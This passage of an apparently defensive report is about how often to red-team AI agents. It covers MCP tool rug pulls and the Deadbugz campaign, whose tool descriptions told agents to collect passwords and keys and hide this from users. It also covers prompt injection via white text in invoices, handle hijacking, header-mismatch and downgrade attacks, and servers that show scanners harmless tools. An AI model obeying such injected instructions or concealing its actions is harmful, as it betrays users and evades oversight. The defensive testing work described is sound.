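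Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in these changes. They chose the servers partly for their publishers' reputation and included only tools that read information, so seven out of 59 is not an estimate for all MCP tools. The changes do show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. Even a reworded error message may matter to a red team, because agents read error messages and act on them.

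### Rug pulls and the Deadbugz campaign

The changes described so far could all be innocent. In a rug pull, someone deliberately alters a tool after a user has approved it, for example by swapping its description, which the MCP-38 catalogue warns about. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described the problem and warned that the new description can contain instructions for the agent.

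*MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) explains that a client fetches tool definitions from the server at runtime. The user approves a definition as it stood at one moment, but MCP doesn't require the client to keep a copy or a hash to compare with later versions. Similarly, a red team that doesn't save the definitions it tested has nothing to compare with later versions.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a disclosure made for the company Pillar Security in August 2026, describes an active campaign that promoted an MCP server with two ordinary tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally at first. After a client had used them a few times, the server began to send different tool descriptions, with instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user.

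The server's published code already contained both the harmless and the malicious instructions, and the rule for switching between them. A short test would have revealed only the harmless ones. To the user, the switch looked like a rug pull, even though the code never changed.

One GitHub account tried to spread the server by proposing 23 changes to unrelated software projects in 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, the projects had closed 19, left four open, and merged none through GitHub. Fogel reports no victims. The campaign is good evidence that attackers have tried this method, but not of how often it works.

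Kraishan's scanner found no malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers it examined, so obvious attacks of this kind seem rare in the registry. However, the scanner would miss disguised instructions. It also read published source code, which may differ from what a remote server runs.

### What a hash check misses

Invariant Labs recommended that clients store a hash of each tool description and compare it before using the tool. Fogel gives similar advice and adds that a client should ask for approval again when a definition changes. This check takes little compute, but what it can detect depends on what the client hashes.

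| What the owner hashes | What a changed hash can reveal | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry record | A new description, package or address | Changes to the live tools |
| Published code | A new release or an edited file | Harmful behaviour already in the code, and changes in outside services |
| Live tool definitions | New wording or new inputs | New behaviour behind the same definition |

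With Deadbugz, the switch would not have changed a hash of the published code. It would have changed a hash of the live tool definitions, but only a client that kept comparing them during use would have noticed. The server also counted each client's calls separately, so a scanner that read the definitions every day but never called the tools would have kept receiving the harmless version.

Other changes, such as the repair of DBHub's read-only mode, don't affect a tool's definition. The documentation tool in the ProbeID study also kept the same version while its answers drifted. A hash also can't detect a tool that was malicious from the start, because the owner would store the malicious definition as the approved one.

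Owners can also check whether a tool's behavior has changed. Chen and colleagues built a checker that sends a tool a set of test requests and compares its answers with trusted earlier answers. They tried it on 16 agent tasks after replacing some of the tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions. The altered tools gave the agent wrong information in 15 of the tasks without the checker and in nine with it.

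All the remaining errors came from two tools. One depended on data that earlier calls had created, and the test requests never created any. The other accepted so few kinds of test request that none of them triggered the altered behaviour. Both tools passed no matter how many of the stored requests the checker used. The checker would also miss a tool that gives correct answers while secretly copying the user's data elsewhere.

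## The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol as a worked case

Changes to a single tool often arrive unannounced, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers publish a list of changes with each new version of the protocol. A system's owner can therefore work out how a new version affects each test in an old red-team report. This is demanding for the version dated 2026-07-28, which the maintainers call the largest revision since launch and which removed several mechanisms that attackers had targeted.

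### Five versions

The notes in this table come mostly from *Protocol Versions*, a list in the documentation of one of the official Model Context Protocol software development kits.

| Version | Days since the previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | | First version |
| 2025-03-26 | 141 | New connection method for remote servers, logins based on the OAuth 2.1 standard, several messages in one batch |
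| 2025-06-18 | 84 | Servers can ask the user for input; no more batches |
| 2025-11-25 | 160 | Servers can send the user to a web page for input |
| 2026-07-28 | 245 | No opening handshake and no sessions |

The gaps measure only the time between incompatible updates, since compatible ones don't change the date.

### One tool call under both versions

In the maintainers' example, a client (the software that connects an agent to a server) calls a tool named "search" to look for "otters". Under version 2025-11-25, the client first sends an "initialize" message with its protocol version, its name and the optional features it supports. The server replies with a session ID. The client can then send the search, and it must attach the session ID to that and every later request. If the server runs as several copies, later requests must reach the copy that issued the ID, or all the copies must share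 a record of sessions.

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the client sends a single message containing the search and the details that used to go into the handshake. Two headers (labelled lines ahead of the message body) give the type of request and the name of the tool. Any copy of the server can answer. The maintainers made the change mainly so that companies could run many copies on ordinary web infrastructure.

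The body of the printed example leaves out the protocol version and the client's list of features, which the Model Context Protocol changelog requires on every request. A red team that copied the example into an attack script would probably get an error from a strict server and could mistake the error for a blocked attack.

The same mistake could affect a whole regression suite. Scripts written for the 2025-11-25 version start with "initialize", and a server that supports only the new version rejects that message. If the suite counts every failed attack as a pass, it would report a perfect score without delivering any attacks. The owner should count these rejections as tests that did not run.

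### Sorting an old report

Suppose the invoice company's red team had also tested the protocol itself, under version 2025-11-25. The table sorts those tests and adds the new ones the revision makes necessary. The sorting is based on the specification, not on attacks on running systems, and it assumes that client and server use only the new version.

| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| Void | Take over a session with a stolen ID; resume another client's interrupted stream; prompt the user when no call is in progress |
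| Still valid | White text in an invoice; commands hidden in a tool's inputs; instructions hidden in a tool's description; login tokens issued for another service |
| Needs rewriting | Swap a tool after approval; ask the user a misleading question during a call; confuse the client about who issued a login; overload the server with long-running tasks |
| Newly needed | Use another user's handle; alter or reuse returned state; make the headers and body disagree; read a private tool list from a shared cache; send false metadata; plant a script in an interactive panel |

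"Still valid" applies to the tests and not to their old results, so the company should rerun these tests too.

### From session IDs to handles

The session tests no longer apply because the new version has no session IDs to steal. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that supports only the new version should not issue session IDs and should ignore any it receives. Clients also can't resume an interrupted stream, so they have to send the request again.

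Some servers still need to keep information between calls. They can now give the model a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary tool input. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose first tool returns the basket number "bsk_8f3a". The model then passes that number to the tools that add a delivery address and confirm the order.

The maintainers consider handles better than hidden sessions because the model can reason about them and carry them from one tool to another. But Backslash Security points out that handles appear in the conversation, unlike the old session IDs. An attacker can therefore inject an instruction telling the agent to reveal a handle or use a different one.

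The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes "state handle hijacking", in which an attacker obtains or guesses a handle and the server doesn't check which user it belongs to. Servers must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and they should make handles hard to guess and tie each one to a logged-in user. A red team can test for this flaw by logging in as one user and presenting another user's handle.

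The invoice company also needs to test whether an injected instruction can make the payment agent use the wrong handle, because an ownership check wouldn't catch this. Suppose the payments server gives each batch of payments a handle. An invoice could contain white text instructing the agent to add a transfer to a batch that staff have already approved. The company owns that batch too, so its handle would pass the ownership check.

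### State that returns through the client

A server sometimes needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call. Under the old version, it could send the client a request over an open connection. It now ends the call with a result marked "input required", which contains the question and often a piece of text called the request state. The client gets the answer and repeats the original call with the answer and the state attached. A server that has kept no record of the first call needs the state to continue the work.

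In the maintainers' example from May, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the state is a string in Base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse. The string decodes to step 1 and the files a, b and c. If a server trusted state like this, someone who controlled the client could let the user approve deleting three files and then substitute others.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), part of the final specification, requires servers to treat the state a client returns as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects access or business decisions, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject altered copies. It should also tie the state to a user, a short expiry time and the original request. A red team therefore has four tests to add: altering the state, presenting it as another user, presenting it after it expires, and attaching it to a different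 request.

A fifth test, and the most important for a payments server, is to send the same approved request twice. The protections above don't guarantee that a state works only once, so a server could follow all of that advice and still pay an invoice twice. The result may also depend on how the firm built its server. The official Python kit protects and checks the state, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, but a developer who writes this part by hand could leave those steps out.

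The new version also lets a server ask for something only while it is processing a request from the client, so the test in which a server prompts the user with no request in progress no longer applies. A hostile server can still ask a misleading question during a legitimate call. The rewritten test would put that question in the result of a call that the user expects.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) identified three weaknesses in the design of the old protocol. One involved sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the client's model to generate text. The protocol did not authenticate the origin of these requests, which made prompt injection possible. The revision restricts sampling to calls in progress and marks it for later removal, but sampling still works, so tests of it are still needed. The other two weaknesses are that servers can claim permissions without proof and that trust spreads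 between servers connected to the same client. The changelog lists no fix for either.

### Cached tool lists

A server's list of tools now comes with a lifetime in milliseconds, and the client may reuse its copy until that time runs out. *Caching*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's PHP SDK, gives an example with a lifetime of one hour. The SDK's default is zero, which prevents reuse.

The old test for swapped tools needs new timing. If the agent's copy of a tool description has a lifetime of one hour, a red team that swaps the tool and tests at once may find the agent still reading the old description while the tool already behaves in the new way. The team should test again after the copy expires. It should also test the reverse case, since an agent might keep following a malicious description for up to an hour after the server has withdrawn it.

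Each list is also marked "private" or "public". A shared proxy may give one user's public list to another, so a server that wrongly marks a list as public could reveal tools that only some users should see. A red team can test this by requesting the list as an administrator and then as an ordinary user.

Every request now states which optional features the client supports, which gives a server another way to show scanners a harmless tool list, as Deadbugz could. Wang and colleagues tested for this by requesting tool lists twice from the same endpoints, declaring different features each time. The tool names matched for all 95 endpoints that answered both requests in October 2026 and all 108 in November. At 95 percent confidence, at most about 3 percent of endpoints return different names, but this estimate does not cover differences in descriptions or behaviour.

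### Headers, logins and extensions

Many companies place a gateway between clients and servers to filter traffic. Under the new version, the gateway can read a tool's name from a header without opening the message body. Suppose it blocks the transfer tool for everyone except the payment agent. An attacker could put "read file" in the header and "make transfer" in the body, and the gateway would let the request through. A server must now reject any request whose header and body don't match, and the red team should test this by sending one.

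The team should then send the same request again, labelled with an older protocol version that doesn't require this check. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that gateways reject such requests instead of trusting their headers.

The login changes deal with mix-up attacks, in which an attacker runs one of the login services that a client uses and tricks the client into sending the attacker a code issued by an honest service. The attacker may be able to use that code to gain access in the user's name. Clients must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes one, before using the code. Login services should include the name but don't yet have to.

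The old mix-up test therefore needs two versions. In the first, the response contains the wrong issuer name, and the client must reject it. In the second, the issuer name is missing, and the right outcome depends on whether the login service advertises that it always includes its name. A third test would move a server to a different login service and check that the client doesn't reuse its old credentials there.

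Long-running tasks have moved out of the core protocol into an extension, an optional part with its own version number. Tests written for the old task design need rewriting because clients now check on a task's progress instead of waiting for its result, and the server decides which calls become tasks. MCP Apps, another extension, lets servers display interactive panels inside an AI application. Two servers with the same MCP version date may now use different versions of an extension, so the date alone is a less complete record of what a red team tested.

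### Tests that the revision leaves alone

Most publicly reported MCP vulnerabilities have little to do with sessions or headers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) covers 24 that researchers and vendors had disclosed by February 2026. In 18 of them, the software passed outside input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. Only three involved gaps in the protocol.

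For example, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git passed tool inputs straight into commands, so an attacker who influenced those inputs could run other commands on the same computer. Anthropic fixed the flaw in a December 2025 release of the server. Moving to a new protocol version would not have fixed it, and a careless rewrite for the new protocol could bring it back. The exact shares are uncertain because there are only 24 cases, all of them disclosed, but they suggest that a large part of an old test suite remains useful.

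The maintainers' security guidance also keeps its warnings about confused deputies and about servers that accept login tokens meant for another service. Attacks that hide white text in invoices belong in this group too, because they target how the model reads a document, which the revision does not change.

### Published security reviews

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri reviewed the revision for the security company Akamai shortly before its release. They list three risks that the revision reduces or removes: session hijacking, unprompted requests from servers, and weak logins. The revision's effect on weak logins seems overstated, since MCP had already adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025.

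They also describe five new risks. The first three are guessed handles or altered state, mismatched headers, and attacks through interactive panels. The fourth is false metadata, such as a client adding "tenant: admin" to a request, which works if the server accepts it without checking. The fifth is a client that starts a resource-intensive background task and disconnects, leaving the server to do the work. The sorting above includes tests for all five.

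Backslash Security's review, as summarised by Forkast, lists six risks. Five match Akamai's, and the sixth is the loss of a standard way to tell servers which folders they should work in. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because both companies worked from the same draft and sell security products. Akamai's review describes possible attacks and reports no tests on working systems, so it is a good source of ideas for a red team but can't show which attacks succeed in practice.

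### Twelve months' notice

Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers used to remove features without a fixed notice period. They introduced message batches in March 2025 and dropped them 84 days later. Under the new policy, a feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the version that first marks it as deprecated (due for removal). The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if attackers are already exploiting the feature or a published security advisory covers it, and removal is the only fix.

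Sampling is one of several features covered by the rule. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the earliest version that could drop it is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027. Removal isn't automatic even then, so the red team should keep its sampling tests until the feature is gone from the company's software.

The rule would have been most useful for sessions and the handshake, but it didn't apply to them. The software company Zuplo notes that the maintainers deleted both outright. The rule also doesn't require notice of new features, which create the need for new tests. Developers had about ten weeks between this revision's release candidate and its final version, which a red team could have used to write its new tests.

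### Why a compatibility suite is not a security test

The maintainers also run a conformance suite, which checks whether software follows the specification. Another new rule requires the suite to have a matching test before a proposed change to the standard can become final. These tests should catch some security problems, such as a server that accepts mismatched headers.

A conformance test sends a known message and checks for a known correct answer, so it can miss the many attacks that break no rule of the protocol. If white text causes the payment agent to request a fraudulent transfer, the request can be well formed, and a server that carries it out has followed the specification. The Git server's flaw was in how it handled inputs after receiving a valid call. Some protections, such as tying handles to users, are only recommended, so a server can leave them out and still conform.

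The maintainers use the suite to score the official software kits, so it also can't reveal dangers that arise only when a system combines several conforming parts.

### Which version servers use

The sorting assumed that both sides had moved to the new version. To check how common that is, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 remote endpoints at random from the official registry. They sent each one a new-style discovery request and an old-style "initialize" request on 24 October 2026 and again on 24 November, without logging in or calling any tools.

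| What the endpoint answered | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| No observable version | 374 | 451 |

Of the endpoints with an observable version, 79.7 percent showed only the old protocol in October and 72.9 percent in November. Most of the endpoints that left the "old only" group did not upgrade. By November, 77 of the original 499 no longer had an observable version, largely because one host with 46 of them had connection failures. Only 27 had started to answer both protocols.

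Even those 27 are weak evidence of a trend, because 16 were under one domain. In October, these 16 had required a login for the new-style request, so they may already have supported the new protocol. Without that domain, 11 of 406 endpoints (2.7 percent) added support for it during the month. When Wang and colleagues allowed for endpoints that share a domain, the 95 percent interval for the share using only the old protocol in November was 59 to 82 percent. It is therefore fairly certain that most of the observable endpoints used only the old protocol, but how fast this is changing is uncertain.

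An earlier preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that 3 of 188 servers supported the new protocol about four weeks after its release. The share in November was 27 percent, but the two figures don't give a growth rate because the studies used different sampling methods and more than half of the later panel's entries joined the registry after the earlier study.

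"The old protocol" also has several versions, so it is more than one target. Of the 523 endpoints that still accepted the old handshake in November, 185 answered with a version older than 2025-11-25. Many other endpoints revealed nothing without a login. A real payments server would probably require one too, so the invoice company should ask its two suppliers directly.

### Testing both versions and the fallback between them

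A client that supports only the new version can't connect to a server that supports only the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise keeping the old handshake as a fallback in clients that need to reach many servers. An owner who follows this advice has to run both the old and new tests, and the tests in the "void" group become valid again for every old-style connection.

The switch between protocol versions needs its own tests. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) describes how a client that supports both the old and new versions finds out what a server supports. With a remote server, the client can try a new-style request first. If the server returns an error that only the new protocol uses, the client stays with the new version and corrects its request. If the error is empty or unfamiliar, the client falls back to the old handshake.

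This could allow a downgrade attack. Someone who controls a proxy between client and server could answer the first request with an empty error page, and the client would fall back to a version with session IDs and fewer checks. A hostile server could offer only the old version. The client may also store the result and reuse it after a restart, so one false response could keep the client on the old version.

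A red team could start with four tests:

- Return an empty error to the client's first request, check whether it falls back, and see whether it ever returns to the new version.
- Send a transfer request with a harmless tool name in the header and an old version label, to see whether the gateway lets it through.
- Create a payment batch over the new protocol, then try to use its handle over the old one while logged in as someone else.
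- Trigger the same confirmation question over both protocols, and check that the user sees the same details and that a refusal stops the payment.

The last test matters because software can deliver the same question by two routes. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that the official Ruby kit converts new-style questions into old-style server requests when the client uses the old protocol. A safeguard that inspects only one route would miss questions sent by the other.

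The official TypeScript kit also lets a client accept only the new version, so the connection fails instead of falling back if the server doesn't support it. That would be impractical for an application that has to reach thousands of servers. It is probably the best choice for the invoice company, which uses only two, once both suppliers support the new version. Until then, the session tests have to stay in the suite.

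## How to choose the interval between evaluations

An owner can plan tests around announced changes, such as a new MCP version, but can find unannounced ones only by testing at intervals. Testing more often costs more but shortens the time that security holes stay open. Reliability engineers faced the same trade-off in the 1960s with equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone checks it.

### The inspection formula

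Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a solution in 1963, and Barlow and Proschan covered it in their 1965 book *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*. The chapter "Inspection Policies" in the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* restates the method and some simpler approximations.

Suppose a full test of the invoice system costs *c*. Harmful changes, which open a route for an attacker, happen at random, λ times a day on average. The company loses *L* a day while a route is open. Each test finds every open route, and the company closes them at once.

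If the company tests every *T* days, it spends *c*/*T* a day on testing. A route opens halfway between two tests on average, so it stays open for *T*/2 days and costs *LT*/2. With λ new routes a day, the total cost per day is

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

The first part falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*))

For example, suppose a test costs $5,000 and a harmful change happens every 50 days on average, so λ is 0.02. Suppose also that *L* is $1,000, as it would be if there were a one-in-ten chance each day that a thief uses the route to steal $10,000. The best interval is then √500, or about 22 days.

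This calculation counts the loss twice when two routes are open at once. If a second route adds nothing to the loss, the company loses *L* on each day that at least one is open. The number of such days in an interval averages *T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ, and the best interval satisfies

1 − e^(−λ*T*)(1 + λ*T*) = *c*λ/*L*

Here the right-hand side is 0.1, and solving for *T* gives about 27 days. The chapter also has a version that minimises the total cost up to the first detected failure, which would give 21 days. The invoice company keeps running its system after each repair, so cost per day is the better measure.

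| Days between tests | Testing cost per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $714 | $67 | $781 |
| 14 | $357 | $128 | $485 |
| 22 | $227 | $191 | $418 |
| 27 | $185 | $227 | $412 |
| 60 | $83 | $418 | $501 |
| 90 | $56 | $536 | $592 |
| 365 | $14 | $863 | $877 |

Any interval from 20 to 35 days costs within 4 percent of the minimum, so the choice between 22 and 27 days matters little. Even a bad estimate of λ, the rate of harmful changes, raises the cost only modestly. An owner who estimated λ at four times its true value would test every 17 days and pay 8 percent more than necessary, while one who estimated it at a quarter of its true value would test every 48 days and pay 12 percent more.

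This tolerance helps because λ is hard to estimate. The studies of the MCP registry counted changes of every kind, most of them probably harmless. For owners who can't estimate λ at all, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible.

If the rate of harmful changes varies over time, the frequency of testing should be proportional to the square root of that rate. New servers in the registry changed about three times as often in their first week as in their tenth. If the harmful share of changes stays the same, an owner should test a server about 1.7 times as often in its first week as in its tenth.

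### Testing announced changes at once

Suppose the company learns of three-quarters of harmful changes as they happen and tests those immediately. The calendar tests then have to catch only the remaining quarter, so λ falls from 0.02 to 0.005. Because λ is under a square root, the approximate interval doubles from 22 to 45 days. The exact condition gives 48 days instead of 27.

The cost of the calendar tests and the remaining losses falls from $412 to $215 a day. But the company doesn't know in advance which announced changes are harmful, so it has to test all of them. If one in ten is harmful, there will be about one announced change a week. A full test after each one would cost about $750 a day, far more than the $197 a day saved. Testing after every announced change saves money only if each test costs less than about $1,300.

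After an ordinary announced change, an owner should therefore run a smaller test aimed at what the change affects. If that test is too narrow, it can miss the problem. When the payments firm made the account number optional, for instance, testing only the tool's new input format could have missed that the company's own check no longer worked.

### When changes come too fast

The left-hand side of the exact condition is below 1 for every interval. If *c*λ/*L* is 1 or more, the equation has no solution, so no calendar schedule is cheaper than not testing.

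A test followed by repairs keeps the system safe until the next harmful change, which is 1/λ days away on average, so it can save at most *L*/λ. In the original example, that is $50,000, ten times the price of the test. If a harmful change happened every five days, the same $5,000 test would save at most $5,000, and usually less.

The approximate formula can produce a testing interval even when never testing would cost less. At one harmful change every five days, it gives an interval of seven days. Testing and losses together would then cost about $1,170 a day, compared with $1,000 for never testing.

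With these costs, the best interval is never shorter than about 17 days. It shortens to that minimum as changes become more frequent, then lengthens if they become more frequent still, because a repaired system soon becomes unsafe again.

An owner in this position can test in response to changes or make the changes less frequent. For example, the company could keep its tools at fixed versions, collect updates for a month and test them together before adopting them. This works only if suppliers let the company choose a version, and operators of remote servers often don't. The company could also look for a cheaper test or reduce the possible loss by lowering the payment agent's transfer limit.

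The cut-off at 1 exists only because the model caps the loss at *L* a day. If each open route adds its own loss, the square-root formula is exact, and some calendar schedule is always better than never testing. The cap is reasonable when one thief can already take everything within reach, but less reasonable when different routes expose different things, such as the bank account and the list of suppliers.

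### Tests that miss holes

Real tests miss things. If each test finds an open route with probability *d*, independently of earlier tests, the route survives (1 − *d*)/*d* tests on average before one finds it. It then stays open for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) days instead of *T*/2. Putting this into the simpler cost formula gives

*T* = √(*c*/(λ*L*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

If *d* is 50 percent, the best interval falls from 22 days to 13. If *d* is 10 percent, it falls to about five days, and the tests alone would cost $975 a day, almost as much as the company would lose by leaving a route open permanently. The company would then do better to spend the money on improving the test.

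The formula also overstates the benefit of repeating a weak test, because misses are rarely independent. For example, if the company ran AutoPI's search that refined a single attack every five days, it would mostly repeat the same misses.

### Attackers who know the schedule

Another weakness of a fixed schedule is that people can exploit it, though machines don't. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who stops paying tax between inspections. A taxpayer who knows when the inspector is coming can resume paying just in time, so Viscolani studies inspections at random times.

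With purely random inspections, knowing when the last one took place doesn't help anyone predict the next. But the average time from a new hole appearing to the next inspection is now the full average gap between inspections, *T*, instead of half the gap as on a fixed schedule. The daily cost becomes *c*/*T* + λ*LT*, which is lowest when *T* = √(*c*/(λ*L*)). This is the best fixed interval divided by √2, or about 16 days in the example. Testing and losses together then cost 41 percent more than on a fixed schedule that no one tries to evade.

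A cheaper compromise is to divide the calendar into windows of about three weeks and test on a random day in each. By the same calculation, this costs only 8 percent more than a fixed schedule. The company should keep the test dates private, because an attacker who learns that a test has just taken place would know that there won't be another until the next window.

Unlike the taxpayer, most people who attack the invoice system can't close a hole before a test and reopen it afterwards, because they can only send invoices. The operator of a tool server can do this by serving harmless tool definitions on test days. Testing on random dates is a good defence against that operator, unless the server can recognise a short test in some other way, as Deadbugz could by counting calls.

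### Five weeks, or somewhere between one and 21

The numbers in the example are invented. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a working paper from October 2026, estimates how quickly evaluations of one real agent lost their value. The agent, Zara, interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

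The paper assumes that the agent's quality takes a random step up or down each week. If *v* is the variance of those steps and κ is the cost of each unit of uncertainty about quality, the best interval between batches is approximately

*h* = √(2*c*/(κ*v*))

This has the same form as the inspection formula because, as the interval grows, the cost of testing again falls proportionally while the loss from waiting rises. The approximation requires each batch to be large enough to measure quality precisely. The paper doesn't calculate a best interval for micro1 because it has no figure for the loss from poor quality.

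It does calculate that an old evaluation would stop being informative after about five weeks. The largest change in quality around a software release was 0.20 standard deviations on the reviewers' combined score. Changes that the firm's release records didn't explain had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week. The variances of these weekly changes add up, so uncertainty grows with the square root of time and reaches 0.20 in about five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether quality had changed by as much as it did around that release.

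The 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, which is too wide to set a schedule. The estimate also depends mostly on a single jump in late May, seven weeks after the previous production release. Without that jump and the releases, the remaining batches are consistent with no change in the agent's quality. The results may therefore have stayed accurate until a sudden change, which is closer to the inspection model than to steady drift. With only one such jump in 134 days, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 24 days to one every 14 years.

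More importantly, the study measured reliability, not resistance to attack. Reviewers looked for problems such as long pauses and audio out of sync with the video. One new tool can make an agent vulnerable without changing its average quality, which can itself vary a good deal without affecting security. The five-week figure is therefore not an estimate of how long red-team results stay valid.

The paper's finding about reviewers applies more directly to security tests. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the raw scores did not show that the agent had improved. A company that adopts a new red team or judge model should therefore use the old one alongside it.

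Second, an evaluation has no value unless the owner can act on it. Reviewers produced findings every two weeks, but micro1 released changes to the production agent only three times in five months, so more frequent tests would probably have added little. A security team has more options, because it can suspend the payment agent on the day of a finding, even if a proper repair takes a month.

### Attackers improve while the system stays the same

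The inspection formula can account for improvements in attack techniques. A newly discovered technique that works against the invoice system has the same effect as a harmful change, so it adds to λ even if the company changes nothing. A regression suite won't contain the new technique, so the company needs new discovery testing.

AI is improving quickly enough to make this urgent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The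 doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

Attackers don't always have access to the best models, and companies can block accounts that misuse them. But anyone can download and run open-weight models, which have no such control. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

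How long open-weight models take to catch up depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind on general benchmark scores. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes a gap of about five months for one specific ability. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and GLM-5.3 was later released with similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but a US government assessment also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

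Open-weight models can also make an unchanged system easier to attack by helping attackers exploit published repairs. When developers publish a repair, anyone who reads the code can find the flaw before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. When a repair is published for a library that the invoice company's document server uses, the risk rises that day, even though nothing on the server has changed.

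These figures can't be used to set a date for the next test. If the rate of discovering working attacks doubled as often as time horizons do, and those discoveries accounted for most of λ, the best interval would halve about every seven months. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a longer time horizon can't be converted into a known probability of fooling a payment agent. Putting white text in an invoice also takes little skill. The gap between open and closed models doesn't account for attackers who manage to use closed ones.

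The figures are more useful for choosing the attacker in a test. A red team that uses the best closed models today previews what people with open-weight models may be able to do in three to seven months. The company should also run a new discovery test when a much stronger attacking model appears, instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

### What existing rules require

Several laws and industry standards specify when to test again. They apply to different organisations and require different kinds of test, so an owner can't simply pick the strictest.

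Version 4.0.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard requires organisations that handle card data to run penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. It also requires scans for known vulnerabilities at least every three months. Scans are cheaper, so running them more often is consistent with the inspection formula, under which a test that costs a quarter as much should run twice as often if it is equally good at finding holes. The standard's examples of significant change include changes to outside service providers, so a new release of a tool server could count, but the owner would have to hear about it to know to retest.

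The EU AI Act relies more on events. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the law's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If an outside body certified the system, the certificate also expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The invoice system probably doesn't count as high-risk, because the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

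This rule is weak for agents that learn, because changes don't count as substantial modifications if they fall within the provider's advance description of how the system will keep learning. A provider could plan for a growing memory without expecting the sharp drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues found. The Act separately requires providers to monitor systems in use, which might reveal such a drop.

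An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement does not cover businesses that use those models. A yearly audit may be a sensible way to check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but it would be a poor way to find a vulnerability that appeared in a customer's system last week.

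The closest match to the invoice system is Microsoft's nonbinding guidance, *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence*. It suggests red teaming high-risk agents every quarter and others every six months, with extra scans after significant changes such as a model upgrade or a new MCP tool connection. Each scan should include the original attacks and new ones. Microsoft sells a product that schedules these scans, and the guidance doesn't explain why a quarter is the right starting point.

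The inspection formula can show what rate of missed harmful changes would justify a fixed interval, such as quarterly testing. With the example's costs, testing every 90 days is best if the extra scans miss a harmful change about once every two years. Yearly testing would be best if they missed one only every 36 years. If each test cost $50,000, yearly testing would be best at about one missed harmful change every three years. These intervals may suit some systems, but they would be too long for a system with frequent silent changes and cheap automated tests.

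There is no agreed way to calculate the interval between evaluations. More broadly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined.

### Calendar, event and combined rules

A calendar rule in effect gives every result an expiry date. It is easy to audit and prompts a new test even when nobody has noticed a change. Its main weakness is that a harmful change made the day after a test can go undetected until the next one.

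An event rule triggers a test immediately, but only after events that the owner can see. It would have missed the late-May jump in Zara's quality, which followed no recorded production release. Events can also be too frequent for any company to run a full red team after each one. Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, calls for continuous independent testing of security products as AI shortens the time defenders have to respond. The same Cisco Talos blog counted 1,415 vulnerability advisories in Microsoft's October 2026 release, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June.

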